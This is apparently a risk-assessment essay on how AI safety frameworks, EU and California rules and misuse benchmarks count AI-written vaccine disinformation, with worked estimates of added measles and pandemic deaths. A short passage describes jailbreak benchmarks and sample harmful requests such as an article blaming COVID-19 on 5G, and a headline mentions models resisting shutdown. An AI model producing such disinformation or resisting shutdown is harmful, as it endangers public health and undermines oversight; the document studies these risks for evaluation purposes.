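Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote several critics of the change. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI and in authoritarian societies. Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that helps people detect AI fakes, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were downgrading risks just as their models came close to posing them.

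An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously defended OpenAI's decision to handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He thought this was reasonable because the risk is hard to test before release and much less clear-cut than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

The blogger thezvi makes the most detailed objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. thezvi suspects that persuasion failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, and argues that although people can in theory reverse its effects, those who have been persuaded may not want to. Vaccine scares partly support this argument. British first-dose MMR uptake took more than a decade to recover, although the government never stopped recommending the vaccine. In Samoa, however, most families who had missed the vaccine accepted it once teams brought it to their doors.

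In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch calls the new framework "totally inadequate" but, unlike some other critics, thinks OpenAI was right to drop persuasion. The blogger worries somewhat about models that manipulate or deceive, and less about models that change people's views.

Etzioni's point has held up well for conversation, where newer models have moved beliefs much further than GPT-4o did, but less well for articles and posts. The anonymous researcher was right that tests before release have a basic limit, since no laboratory can find out how many parents a future campaign will reach. But that is a reason to estimate reach by other means, and terms of service don't provide an estimate.

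### The return of manipulation in 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The EU's Code of Practice singles out the same four, so European rules probably explain why OpenAI covers manipulation again.

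OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion". That wording covers an organised effort to turn parents against a vaccine, but probably not a lone seller of fake menopause cures.

The framework treats a risk as severe if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for it, but says it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks. It suggests that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

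Monitoring how people use a model can reveal a misinformation campaign that no test would have predicted. But it begins only after people start using the model, and it shows what users asked for more readily than who read the output. To find out how many parents saw an article, for example, an assessor needs data from the platform that carried it.

OpenAI now has two definitions of severe harm in force. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the threshold of thousands of deaths remains alongside the newer one. This may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, mainly because of its models' hacking abilities. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing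 framework's cybersecurity threshold to a new model. An assessor should check whether the rewrite is finished before relying on the five criteria.

### Google DeepMind, the EU, California and Anthropic

Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and kept it in the April 2026 version. In that version, a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts in a way that would reasonably result in extra harm "at severe scale". The company measures that extra harm against a world without generative AI, which makes it a form of uplift. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or require the harm to come from a single incident.

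The change has to come about "over the course of interactions with the model", which narrows the scope considerably. A chatbot that talks parents out of vaccination could qualify, but an article that someone generates and posts on Facebook apparently could not, because most of its readers never interact with the model.

Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's new manipulation tests include studies with human participants. The experiment with fictitious food supplements is part of this work, and its use of a health task suggests the company regards some health decisions as high-stakes.

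The 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover CBRN weapons and misaligned models, but not manipulation. A tracked level for manipulation would suit vaccine disinformation well, and Google DeepMind leaves open adding more levels. In its independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

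The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers health more clearly. ALLAI (2025) explains that companies that sign the Code must list possible systemic risks of several broad types, including risks to public health. They must also pay particular attention to four specified risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. A company's assessment could therefore include vaccine disinformation either as a public health risk or as harmful manipulation.

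Health misinformation's position under the Code is uncertain for two reasons. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomes the mention of harmful manipulation but calls the current framing too vague to capture the risks to democracy, and a company deciding whether a vaccine campaign counts would have the same problem. The AI Act also ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. For that reason, the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter say in a document published by artificialintelligenceact.eu that they expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company could argue that its newest model adds no systemic risk because older models already write persuasive vaccine falsehoods.

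California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, signed in September 2025, excludes health misinformation much more clearly. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. Posting AI-written vaccine claims involves none of these, so the harm falls outside the definition regardless of the number of deaths. The Act also excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, which describes most anti-vaccine claims.

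In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered them too poorly understood to include in its commitments. Its separate usage policy has prohibited false or misleading medical information. Anthropic has revised both documents since 2024, so an assessor should check the current versions.

A group that posts AI-written articles and a group that runs an anti-vaccine chatbot can get different answers under the same rules.

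| Rules | AI-written articles and posts | Anti-vaccine chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Outside | Outside |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Inside if part of a coordinated campaign | Inside if part of a coordinated campaign |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | Apparently outside | Inside if the harm is severe enough |
| EU Code of Practice | In doubt | In doubt, with a stronger case for inclusion |
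| California's Act | Outside | Outside |
| Anthropic (2024 scaling policy) | Outside, but against usage rules | Outside, but against usage rules |

### The single-incident problem

Suppose an AI-assisted campaign lowers measles vaccination and sixty children die as a result. If they all die in one outbreak, the toll passes OpenAI's marker of 50. But if the deaths are spread over two years and twenty separate outbreaks, with three in each, the toll passes the marker only if the whole campaign counts as the incident.

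The 83 measles deaths in Samoa came from a single outbreak and would meet the threshold on either reading, although nobody knows what share misinformation caused. The roughly 720 excess methanol deaths in Iran would meet it if the alcohol rumour counts as one incident, but perhaps not if each bootlegger's bad batch counts separately. The 12 American measles deaths that the CDC had counted by early December 2026 would not meet it even if every outbreak that year had a common cause.

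The marker can also rank a smaller harm above a larger one. If an AI-assisted campaign caused a fifth of the missed vaccinations in an outbreak that killed 60 people, its share would be roughly 12 deaths, but a regulator could say the model materially contributed to an incident with 60. A second campaign that was entirely responsible for three deaths in each of 20 outbreaks would do five times as much harm without passing the marker in any of them.

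For measles in a rich country, the scattered pattern is far more likely. At the central value, 51 deaths correspond to about 127,500 permanently lost vaccinations. If each parent became 0.2 percentage points less likely to vaccinate, the campaign would have to reach about 64 million parents for months, and the deaths would almost certainly be spread over many places and years. A campaign could pass the marker with a much smaller audience if it targeted a community with low vaccination coverage and poor hospitals, or if it promoted a poison as a remedy.

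The argument for counting scattered deaths starts from the fact that sixty families lose a child whether the deaths happen in one incident or separately. Health agencies already count deaths that nobody can trace to a particular event, such as those from air pollution. Assessors also judge rare disasters by their expected harm. An attack that would kill 60,000 people and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected toll of sixty deaths a year. A steady harm that kills sixty people every year has the same expected toll, but a single-incident rule would count it as zero.

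The argument for leaving such harm to ordinary usage rules is mostly that the remedies for severe risks suit it poorly. A company that finds a severe risk may delay a release or pay for much tighter security, but neither does much about articles that older models can already write. Slow harm also gives health officials time to notice falling uptake and run catch-up campaigns. Google DeepMind similarly cites the "lower velocity of harm" and the possibility of "social defenses" as reasons against costly security measures for manipulation. Because causes are uncertain, a company could rarely tell whether a threshold based on scattered deaths had been passed. And with more than a billion people using AI, many minor faults probably cause a few scattered deaths each year. If all of them counted as catastrophic risks, the label would mean little. OpenAI gives a related reason for its own high bar,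 saying it wants the most severe risks to get attention in proportion to their size.

These are good reasons for a company to use cheaper safeguards against slow harm, but they don't justify leaving the deaths out of an assessor's estimate. The social defences may also be weakest where they matter most, because misinformation that makes parents distrust health officials also makes a catch-up vaccination campaign harder. An assessor can account for slow harm by recording both the deaths in the worst plausible single outbreak and the expected deaths over a fixed period, such as two years. The first number shows whether a legal or company threshold applies, and the second allows a comparison with other risks. OpenAI's wording permits this because it gives the single-incident marker as one example of severe harm.

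### How misuse benchmarks count health misinformation

Public misuse benchmarks are lists of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether a model refuses. They usually include health misinformation as a small part of a broader category. JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 requests in ten equal categories. Its disinformation category includes a request for an article blaming COVID-19 on 5G phone networks and another for proof that the Earth is flat. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) also has a category for misinformation and disinformation, but none for health misinformation alone.

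Both benchmarks report the share of requests for which an attack succeeds, and every request counts equally. In JailbreakBench, the 5G article therefore has the same weight as instructions for making a bomb. Suppose one model complies with only the ten disinformation requests, and another complies with only the ten physical-harm requests. Both fail on 10% of the benchmark. If an assessor gave each physical-harm request 20 times the weight of a disinformation request, the second model would score 20 times worse than the first.

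Equal counting suits the main purpose of these benchmarks, to compare ways of attacking and defending models. Someone testing whether a new safeguard stops an attack may not care which topics are more dangerous. Equal counting becomes a problem when a reader treats the overall percentage as a measure of risk.

StrongREJECT (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by averaging two ratings, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. For disinformation, this is a real improvement on counting refusals, because a polished article will persuade more people than a weak one. But the score measures the quality of the answer, not the harm that would follow if someone used it. An excellent article about a flat Earth can outscore a mediocre one that would frighten parents away from a vaccine.

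Health-specific tests have the same limitation. In the test of six public chatbots described earlier, the claim that vaccines cause autism counted as much as the claim that sunscreen causes cancer, although only the autism claim can lead to outbreaks. A chatbot that refused every autism request and complied with every sunscreen request would get the same score as one that did the opposite.

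## Calculating the risk and setting its weight in an evaluation

To decide how much more a bomb recipe should count than a false vaccine article, an assessor has to estimate how much harm each would add. In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a six-step method by Murray and colleagues for making such estimates. They developed it for cyberattacks, but an assessor can adapt each step to vaccine disinformation.

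| Step | For cyberattacks | For vaccine disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of attacker, target and attack, then keep the common and plausible ones | Combine types of campaigner, audience and content |
| 2. Build a model of each | Attackers × attempts per year × chance of success × damage | People exposed × fall in probability of vaccination × harm per lost vaccination |
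| 3. Estimate the baseline | Crime data and case studies that involve little or no AI | Vaccination records and studies of scares from before chatbots |
| 4. Choose indicators of what AI can do | Benchmarks of hacking tasks | Persuasion trials, platform data and fact-checkers' records |
| 5. Estimate uplift | Experts judge how each factor changes as models solve harder tasks | Experts judge how exposure and vaccination change as trial results change |
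| 6. Combine the factors | Computer simulation | Computer simulation, with rare extremes modelled separately |

The second step needs the most change. In SaferAI's cyber models, an attacker who fails at any stage does no damage. An anti-vaccine campaign seldom succeeds or fails outright, because it may put off one parent in a thousand, so the model has to replace the chance of success with the fall in the probability of vaccination.

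The baseline is easier to estimate because the Italian tweets date from 2013 to 2018 and the Facebook data from early 2021. Both predate ChatGPT, so they describe misinformation that people wrote themselves. To test whether their expert reviewer was paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. An assessor could plant errors in the same way before relying on a vaccine expert's approval.

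Good indicators are hard to find. SaferAI looks for benchmarks that the best models still fail, that researchers trust and that resemble the real task. Tests of whether a chatbot refuses to write a false article are a poor guide to how many vaccinations are lost. Fact-checkers' records are closer to real-world events. The rating method that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied to the British items has been in use since 2024 in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, and in some cases it also indicates the scale, severity and duration of an item's likely effects. Repeating these ratings every year could show whether harmful AI-made claims are becoming more common.

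In the fifth step, experts make their estimates alone, then discuss and revise them, and the organisers combine the revised figures. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine experts did this for one ransomware scenario and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The number of parents whom AI newly exposes to false claims is also a quantity, and there is even less data on it. SaferAI also tried using a language model to simulate the experts. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the humans', and its estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes less than a tenth of theirs, so an assessor who replaces the experts with a model could get a very different result.

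### Does the method suit a diffuse harm?

Murray and colleagues want their method to cover harmful manipulation because it involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Vaccine disinformation is a form of harmful manipulation, and a campaign against one vaccine has all three. But such disinformation is also a diffuse harm, like disruption of the labour market, and they do not claim that their method covers diffuse harms. Distrust can build up over years, refusal can become normal among neighbours, and a politician can adopt the campaign's claims. No single actor causes these effects, and they have no obvious end.

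An assessor can avoid part of the problem by limiting the calculation to, for example, one vaccine, one year's births and the infections that follow, leaving out any wider loss of trust. The result will be too low by an unknown amount, so the assessor should list the omitted effects next to it instead of treating them as zero.

Feedback effects are harder to model. In the comments on SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader called Fabien argues that attacks would multiply if they proved profitable, and that defenders would spend more if losses grew. Fabien would rather ask experts to estimate the total risk directly, since they can account for these reactions. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people can see where they disagree when a model has explicit parts. It accepts that treating the factors as independent is a limitation and hopes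 to use both approaches in future.

Both arguments apply to vaccines. An outbreak prompts catch-up clinics and changes parents' minds, so a simple multiplication can overstate the harm of a large fall in uptake. A direct estimate from a panel of epidemiologists would be a useful check, but readers could not tell from a single number whether the panel's members disagreed about measles or about AI.

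### A routine year of MMR vaccination

The routine case follows children born in the United States in one year. Most of its inputs are assumptions, including the two that most affect the number of lost vaccinations.

| | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | 3.6 million | Approximate US figure |
| Fall in MMR uptake caused by online misinformation without AI | 0.1 points | 1 point | 3 points | Assumed |
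| Lost vaccinations without AI | 3,600 | 36,000 | 108,000 | Calculated |
| Increase in that effect from AI | 0% | 10% | 100% | Assumed |
| Lost vaccinations added by AI | 0 | 3,600 | 108,000 | Calculated |
| Deaths per lost vaccination | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 280 | Estimated from US cases and projections |
| Deaths added by AI | 0 | 1.4 | 386 | Calculated |

The assumed fall of one point is generous, because it is five times the 0.2 points suggested earlier for people who see vaccine-skeptical content for months, and it applies to every family, including those who see none. If the fall were 0.2 points, AI would add 720 lost vaccinations and about 0.3 deaths. The high value of three points is slightly more than the entire fall in kindergarten MMR coverage since 2019–20, which had several causes.

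The 10% increase is lower than the product of the earlier multipliers for persuasion and exposure, because AI writes only part of the content and many of the people it newly reaches see only a post or two. If AI accounts for a third of exposure, half of that exposure is additional, and newly reached people are affected a third as much as regular viewers, the increase is about 9%. The increase is 24% if newly reached people are affected as much as regular viewers.

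The calculation also assumes that no child who misses the vaccination gets it later, which makes the result too high. The deaths it counts would occur over many years, as the children in that year's group were exposed to the virus. If the same number of children missed the vaccination every year, annual deaths would eventually level off at about the calculated total.

A separate model gives some support for the central death rate of one per 2,500 lost vaccinations. Common Health Coalition's *More Illness, Greater Cost* describes a Yale analysis that projects more than 17,000 measles cases, 4,000 hospital admissions and 36 preventable deaths a year if MMR coverage falls by a further 1% every year until 2030. If that means the share of each year's newborns who go unvaccinated rises by one percentage point annually, the five years would include about 540,000 lost vaccinations and 180 deaths,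 or one death per 3,000 lost vaccinations. The Yale researchers may have applied the decline differently.

Deaths are a small part of the cost of measles in a rich country. *The health and economic repercussions of declining MMR coverage* (Pandey, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each American case in 2025 cost $104,629. CIDRAP's *2025 measles resurgence carries estimated $244 million price tag* gives the total for the year. At 0.2 cases per lost vaccination, AI would add 720 measles cases in the central case, at a cost of about $75 million. The cost per case would probably fall in a large epidemic, because officials could not trace every patient's contacts.

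### A pandemic vaccination campaign

The pandemic case starts from the Facebook study's rough figure of 3 million lost vaccinations and assumes the same increase from AI. The number of deaths prevented per vaccination comes from the COVID-19 studies discussed earlier.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost vaccinations without AI | 3 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Increase from AI | 0% | 10% | 100% |
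| Lost vaccinations added by AI | 0 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Deaths prevented per vaccination | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 840 | 1 in 170 |
| Deaths added by AI | 0 | 357 | About 17,600 |

The central rate comes from the Canadian panel's simulation, in which 2.35 million extra vaccinations prevented 2,800 deaths. The low rate comes from comparing two of the panel's scenarios. Having everyone accept the vaccine, instead of only those who had believed COVID-19 was a hoax or exaggerated, added 1.95 million vaccinations but prevented only about 200 more deaths.

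Jia and colleagues estimated that 232,000 American deaths were preventable. For the high rate, an assessor can divide that number by about 40 million, the number of adults who chose not to get vaccinated according to the Johns Hopkins figures. The result is probably too high, because some of the people who died were unvaccinated for other reasons.

The figure of 3 million lost vaccinations is the most doubtful. If the more cautious figure of 330,000 is right, AI would add 39 deaths in the central case and about 1,900 in the highest case. If anti-vaccine tweets were the only source of misinformation and caused 14,000 refusals, the central estimate would be about two deaths. The estimates would be higher for a pandemic that killed more young people than COVID-19 did, because each refusal would be more dangerous.

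These totals cover a whole pandemic, not a single year. If a pandemic with a mass vaccination campaign happened once every 50 years (a frequency chosen only for illustration), the central figure would average about seven deaths a year.

### Combining the ranges

Multiplying all the high values gives 386 deaths in the routine case. Reaching that number would require misinformation to be at its most harmful, AI to double its effect, and each lost vaccination to do as much damage as it would after a large national decline. If each high value had a one-in-20 chance of being reached and the three were independent, the chance of reaching all three would be one in 8,000. Misinformation and AI together would also have to lower vaccine uptake by six points, but kindergarten coverage fell by only 2.8 points in six years. The kindergarten figures do not rule out a six-point drop, since today's toddlers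 will not appear in them for several years.

Monte Carlo simulation gives a more useful range. A computer draws a value for each factor, picking likely values more often than unlikely ones, then multiplies the values together and records the result. It does this many thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how probable each level of harm is. Righetti (2025) ran 100,000 such draws in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

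The idea can be tried by hand. Suppose each of the three uncertain factors in the routine case has a 20% chance of taking its low value, a 60% chance of its central value and a 20% chance of its high value. There are then 27 combinations:

| Deaths added by AI | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Up to 1.4 | 49% |
| 3 to 15 | 23% |
| 39 to 43 | 5% |
| 129 or more | 3% |

The median is 1.4 deaths, but the mean is 11. The few very high results raise the mean, and no low result can lower it by as much, because deaths can't fall below zero. An assessor who reports only the central case would understate the expected harm almost eightfold. In the pandemic case, the same probabilities give a mean of about 1,500 deaths, compared with a central figure of 357.

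The mean depends on the shape the assessor gives each range. For quantities without a natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a curve called the PERT distribution, whose mean is easy to calculate:

**Mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6**

For the increase from AI, that is (0 + 40 + 100) ÷ 6, or about 23%. Treating all three ranges this way gives a mean of about nine deaths in the routine case. The two methods agree well enough here, but both depend heavily on the top of each range, where there is the least evidence.

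Narrow ranges can reverse a result. In two of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the total risk. This was partly because the language model playing the experts estimated that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly because it gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the high values and lowered the mean. Comparing harm with and without AI is fair only if the assessor treats uncertainty the same way in both estimates.

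#### When the factors move together

The table above assumes that the three factors are unrelated. In practice, a large fall in uptake also makes each lost vaccination more harmful, because measles spreads more easily once coverage drops below the herd immunity threshold. If these two factors always take their low, central or high values together, the mean doubles from 11 deaths to 22, and the chance of the worst combination rises from one in 125 to one in 25. If the increase from AI also moved with them, the mean would be 78 deaths and the chance of the worst combination would be one in five.

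Some links between factors narrow the range instead. If a steep fall in uptake prompts a quick catch-up campaign, high values of one factor go with lower values of another. Murray and colleagues suggest adding any shared cause to the model as a separate factor. For vaccines, that could be local trust in health services, since low trust would make parents easier to persuade with misinformation and a catch-up campaign less effective.

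SaferAI also warns that its method probably underestimates the total when rare disasters cause most of the harm and recommends modelling those separately. For measles, an assessor could add an outbreak like Samoa's, which killed 83 people. If misinformation caused half of the missed vaccinations and AI increased that effect by 10%, AI would account for about four of the deaths.

### Finding the factor that matters most

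An assessor can find which factor matters most by changing one at a time and leaving the others at their central values. It also helps to calculate how far the mean would fall if new research ruled out every value above a factor's central value.

| Factor | Deaths as it goes from low to high | Mean if research ruled out the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in uptake from misinformation | 0.1 to 4.3 | 7.4 |
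| Increase from AI | 0 to 14.4 | 3.4 |
| Deaths per lost vaccination | 0.1 to 12.9 | 3.7 |

Most of the research has been on how misinformation affects uptake, but that effect contributes least to the uncertainty here. Fixing either of the other two factors at its central value would remove any chance of more than 50 deaths, while fixing the fall in uptake would not. This ranking depends on the ranges used, so an assessor who thought uptake could fall by anywhere from zero to ten points would get a different answer.

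Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when factors change together. SaferAI therefore also uses Borgonovo's delta, which compares the whole spread of results before and after fixing one factor. In its cyber models, all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. For vaccines, research money is probably best spent on the AI factor, because better measurements of measles would not reduce the uncertainty about AI.

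### Comparison with biological and cyber misuse

Righetti estimates the risk from biological misuse in which a single person or very small group makes a virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti assumes that future AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, that it also helps with planning an attack, and that nobody adds further safeguards. Under these assumptions, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If an epidemic took off, it would kill about 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

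The 12,000 extra deaths a year are about 8,000 times the 1.4 in the routine MMR case. Comparing the two numbers is reasonable because both appear to be medians. Multiplying Righetti's central values, 1.05% and 2.5 million, gives about 26,000 deaths instead of 14,000, so comparing means would probably widen the absolute gap.

Part of the gap exists because Righetti counts deaths worldwide, while the MMR calculation covers only the United States. But even if the worldwide number for MMR were 100 times the American one, it would be 144 deaths a year, about 1% of the biological estimate.

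The biological estimate is also very uncertain. Righetti's range for the scenario with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year, and the median estimate among the experts and forecasters who reviewed the work was 8,000 instead of 14,000. In a separate survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities. That increase implies at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

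For cyberattacks, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) considers programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It estimates that if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the rare, powerful code such a worm needs, expected damage would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. It puts the worst case at around $100 billion, based on more destructive versions of two worms from 2017. Its survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round and came before Anthropic's Mythos model, which is much better at this kind of work.

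| Risk from AI | Expected extra harm per year | Worst case considered |
|---|---|---|
| MMR misinformation, US | 1.4 deaths (median) or 11 (mean); $75 million in the central case | 386 deaths, spread over many years and outbreaks |
| Pandemic vaccine misinformation, US | 7 deaths (central) or 30 (mean), if there is one pandemic every 50 years | About 17,600 deaths in one pandemic |
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker, worldwide | About 12,000 deaths | 10 million deaths |
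| Data-destroying worms | $1 billion to $10 billion | About $100 billion |

These risks rank differently by expected deaths than by worst case. The routine and pandemic cases are within a factor of five or so of each other in expected deaths, but the pandemic's worst case is about 45 times as bad. A company that looks only at averages would miss the one scenario in which vaccine disinformation could cause thousands of deaths. Looking only at worst cases would exaggerate risks, because almost any risk has a terrible worst case if you ignore how likely it is. For example, according to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week to be catastrophic. That would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

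The biological and worm estimates also describe what would happen if AI reached a specified level of ability and developers added no safeguards, whereas the vaccine estimates describe AI roughly as it is now. An assessor should therefore give the full biological weight only to a model that might have crossed Righetti's thresholds.

Ordinary cybercrime is the closest parallel to vaccine disinformation, because many small incidents cause the harm in both. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates the total at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase would add $100 billion, enough to cross thresholds that some companies use, even without a major attack. A diffuse harm can therefore deserve a high weight if its baseline is large enough. The baseline for MMR misinformation is much smaller. In the central case without AI,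 it causes 7,200 measles cases at a cost of about $750 million, so AI would add less than $1 billion even if it doubled the effect.

### Choosing how to treat the risk

A company can require a model to be safe on a given risk before releasing it, monitor the risk, or leave it to ordinary usage rules. The choice should depend on the harm from the model under review as well as the harm from AI as a whole. The following rule uses a probability of 5%. This figure is a policy choice, and a more cautious company could set it lower.

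| Treatment | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Condition for release | There is at least a 5% chance that within a year this model alone would add harm above the severity threshold, and safeguards or delay would prevent most of it |
| Tracked risk with monitoring | In a plausible scenario, there is at least a 5% chance that AI as a whole would add harm above the threshold |
| Ordinary usage rules | Neither is true |

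In the routine MMR case, all AI systems together have about a 3% chance of adding more than 50 deaths, even if scattered deaths count towards the threshold. On its own, that case requires only ordinary usage rules, which a company should still enforce.

The pandemic case supports tracking the risk. If a pandemic happened, there would be a 16% chance that AI as a whole would add at least 2,000 deaths, using the same 20%, 60% and 20% probabilities. That many deaths would meet OpenAI's older definition of severe harm. But the pandemic case does not justify a condition for release in a normal year. If withholding one model prevented a tenth of the harm, which is an invented share, it would prevent at most about 1,800 deaths, and there would probably be no pandemic that year.

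The answer could change once a pandemic began. With the same invented share, there would be a 28% chance that one model would add more than 50 deaths. OpenAI's newer marker is 50 deaths from a single incident, so the company would have to decide whether the whole pandemic counted as one incident. If it did, and if safeguards on the model would work, the rule would require OpenAI to address vaccine disinformation before releasing the model.

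For now, tracked risk with monitoring is the best fit for vaccine disinformation as a whole. A company would repeat a persuasion trial with each major model, search for coordinated anti-vaccine campaigns among its users, and decide in advance which results would trigger a review. It would also prepare stricter safeguards that it could switch on quickly in a pandemic.

The comparison with biological misuse suggests that a benchmark with mixed topics should give a request for vaccine disinformation about a hundredth of the weight of a request for serious help in making an epidemic virus. The estimates are too rough to distinguish 1% from 2%, so weights need only be set to the nearest power of ten.

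SaferAI does not yet recommend basing decisions on the exact numbers from its own cyber models, and the estimates here rest on weaker data. These estimates are more useful for ruling out clearly wrong ways to treat a risk in an evaluation. For example, a release condition on routine MMR disinformation would be justified only if the harm from a single model were many times greater than even the mean estimate for all AI systems together.

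### What should raise or lower the weight

The most useful new evidence would be about the increase from AI. A platform could limit the reach of AI-made posts in some randomly chosen regions and compare total exposure to vaccine claims there with exposure elsewhere. This would show how many people who see AI-made claims would otherwise have seen similar claims made by people. If nearly all of the AI-made exposure only replaced exposure to human-made claims, the 100% increase would be untenable and the expected number of deaths would fall by about two thirds.

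Evidence from vaccination records could justify raising the weight. If uptake had followed the same trend in different places for years, then fell faster where AI-made vaccine claims spread widely, that would be the first direct evidence of an effect on behaviour. National totals will not be sensitive enough to show this effect, because in the central case AI lowers uptake by 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to separate from ordinary year-to-year changes. GovAI reaches a similar conclusion about cybercrime, where the data are too incomplete to detect a modest increase from AI directly.

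Evidence that an anti-vaccine group had built a popular chatbot would also justify a higher weight, because the strongest results for AI persuasion come from conversation. The chatbot's number of users would matter more than its quality. The case for a higher weight would be stronger if a trial found that conversations with AI changed recorded vaccination rates more than conversations with people did, even if the AI had argued in favour of the vaccine.

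The weight can change even if AI does not. If American MMR coverage kept falling, each lost vaccination would lead to more cases, and the same misinformation campaign could do up to six times as much harm. A successful catch-up vaccination drive would have the opposite effect. An assessor should update the estimate when new coverage figures come out, as well as when a company releases a new model.
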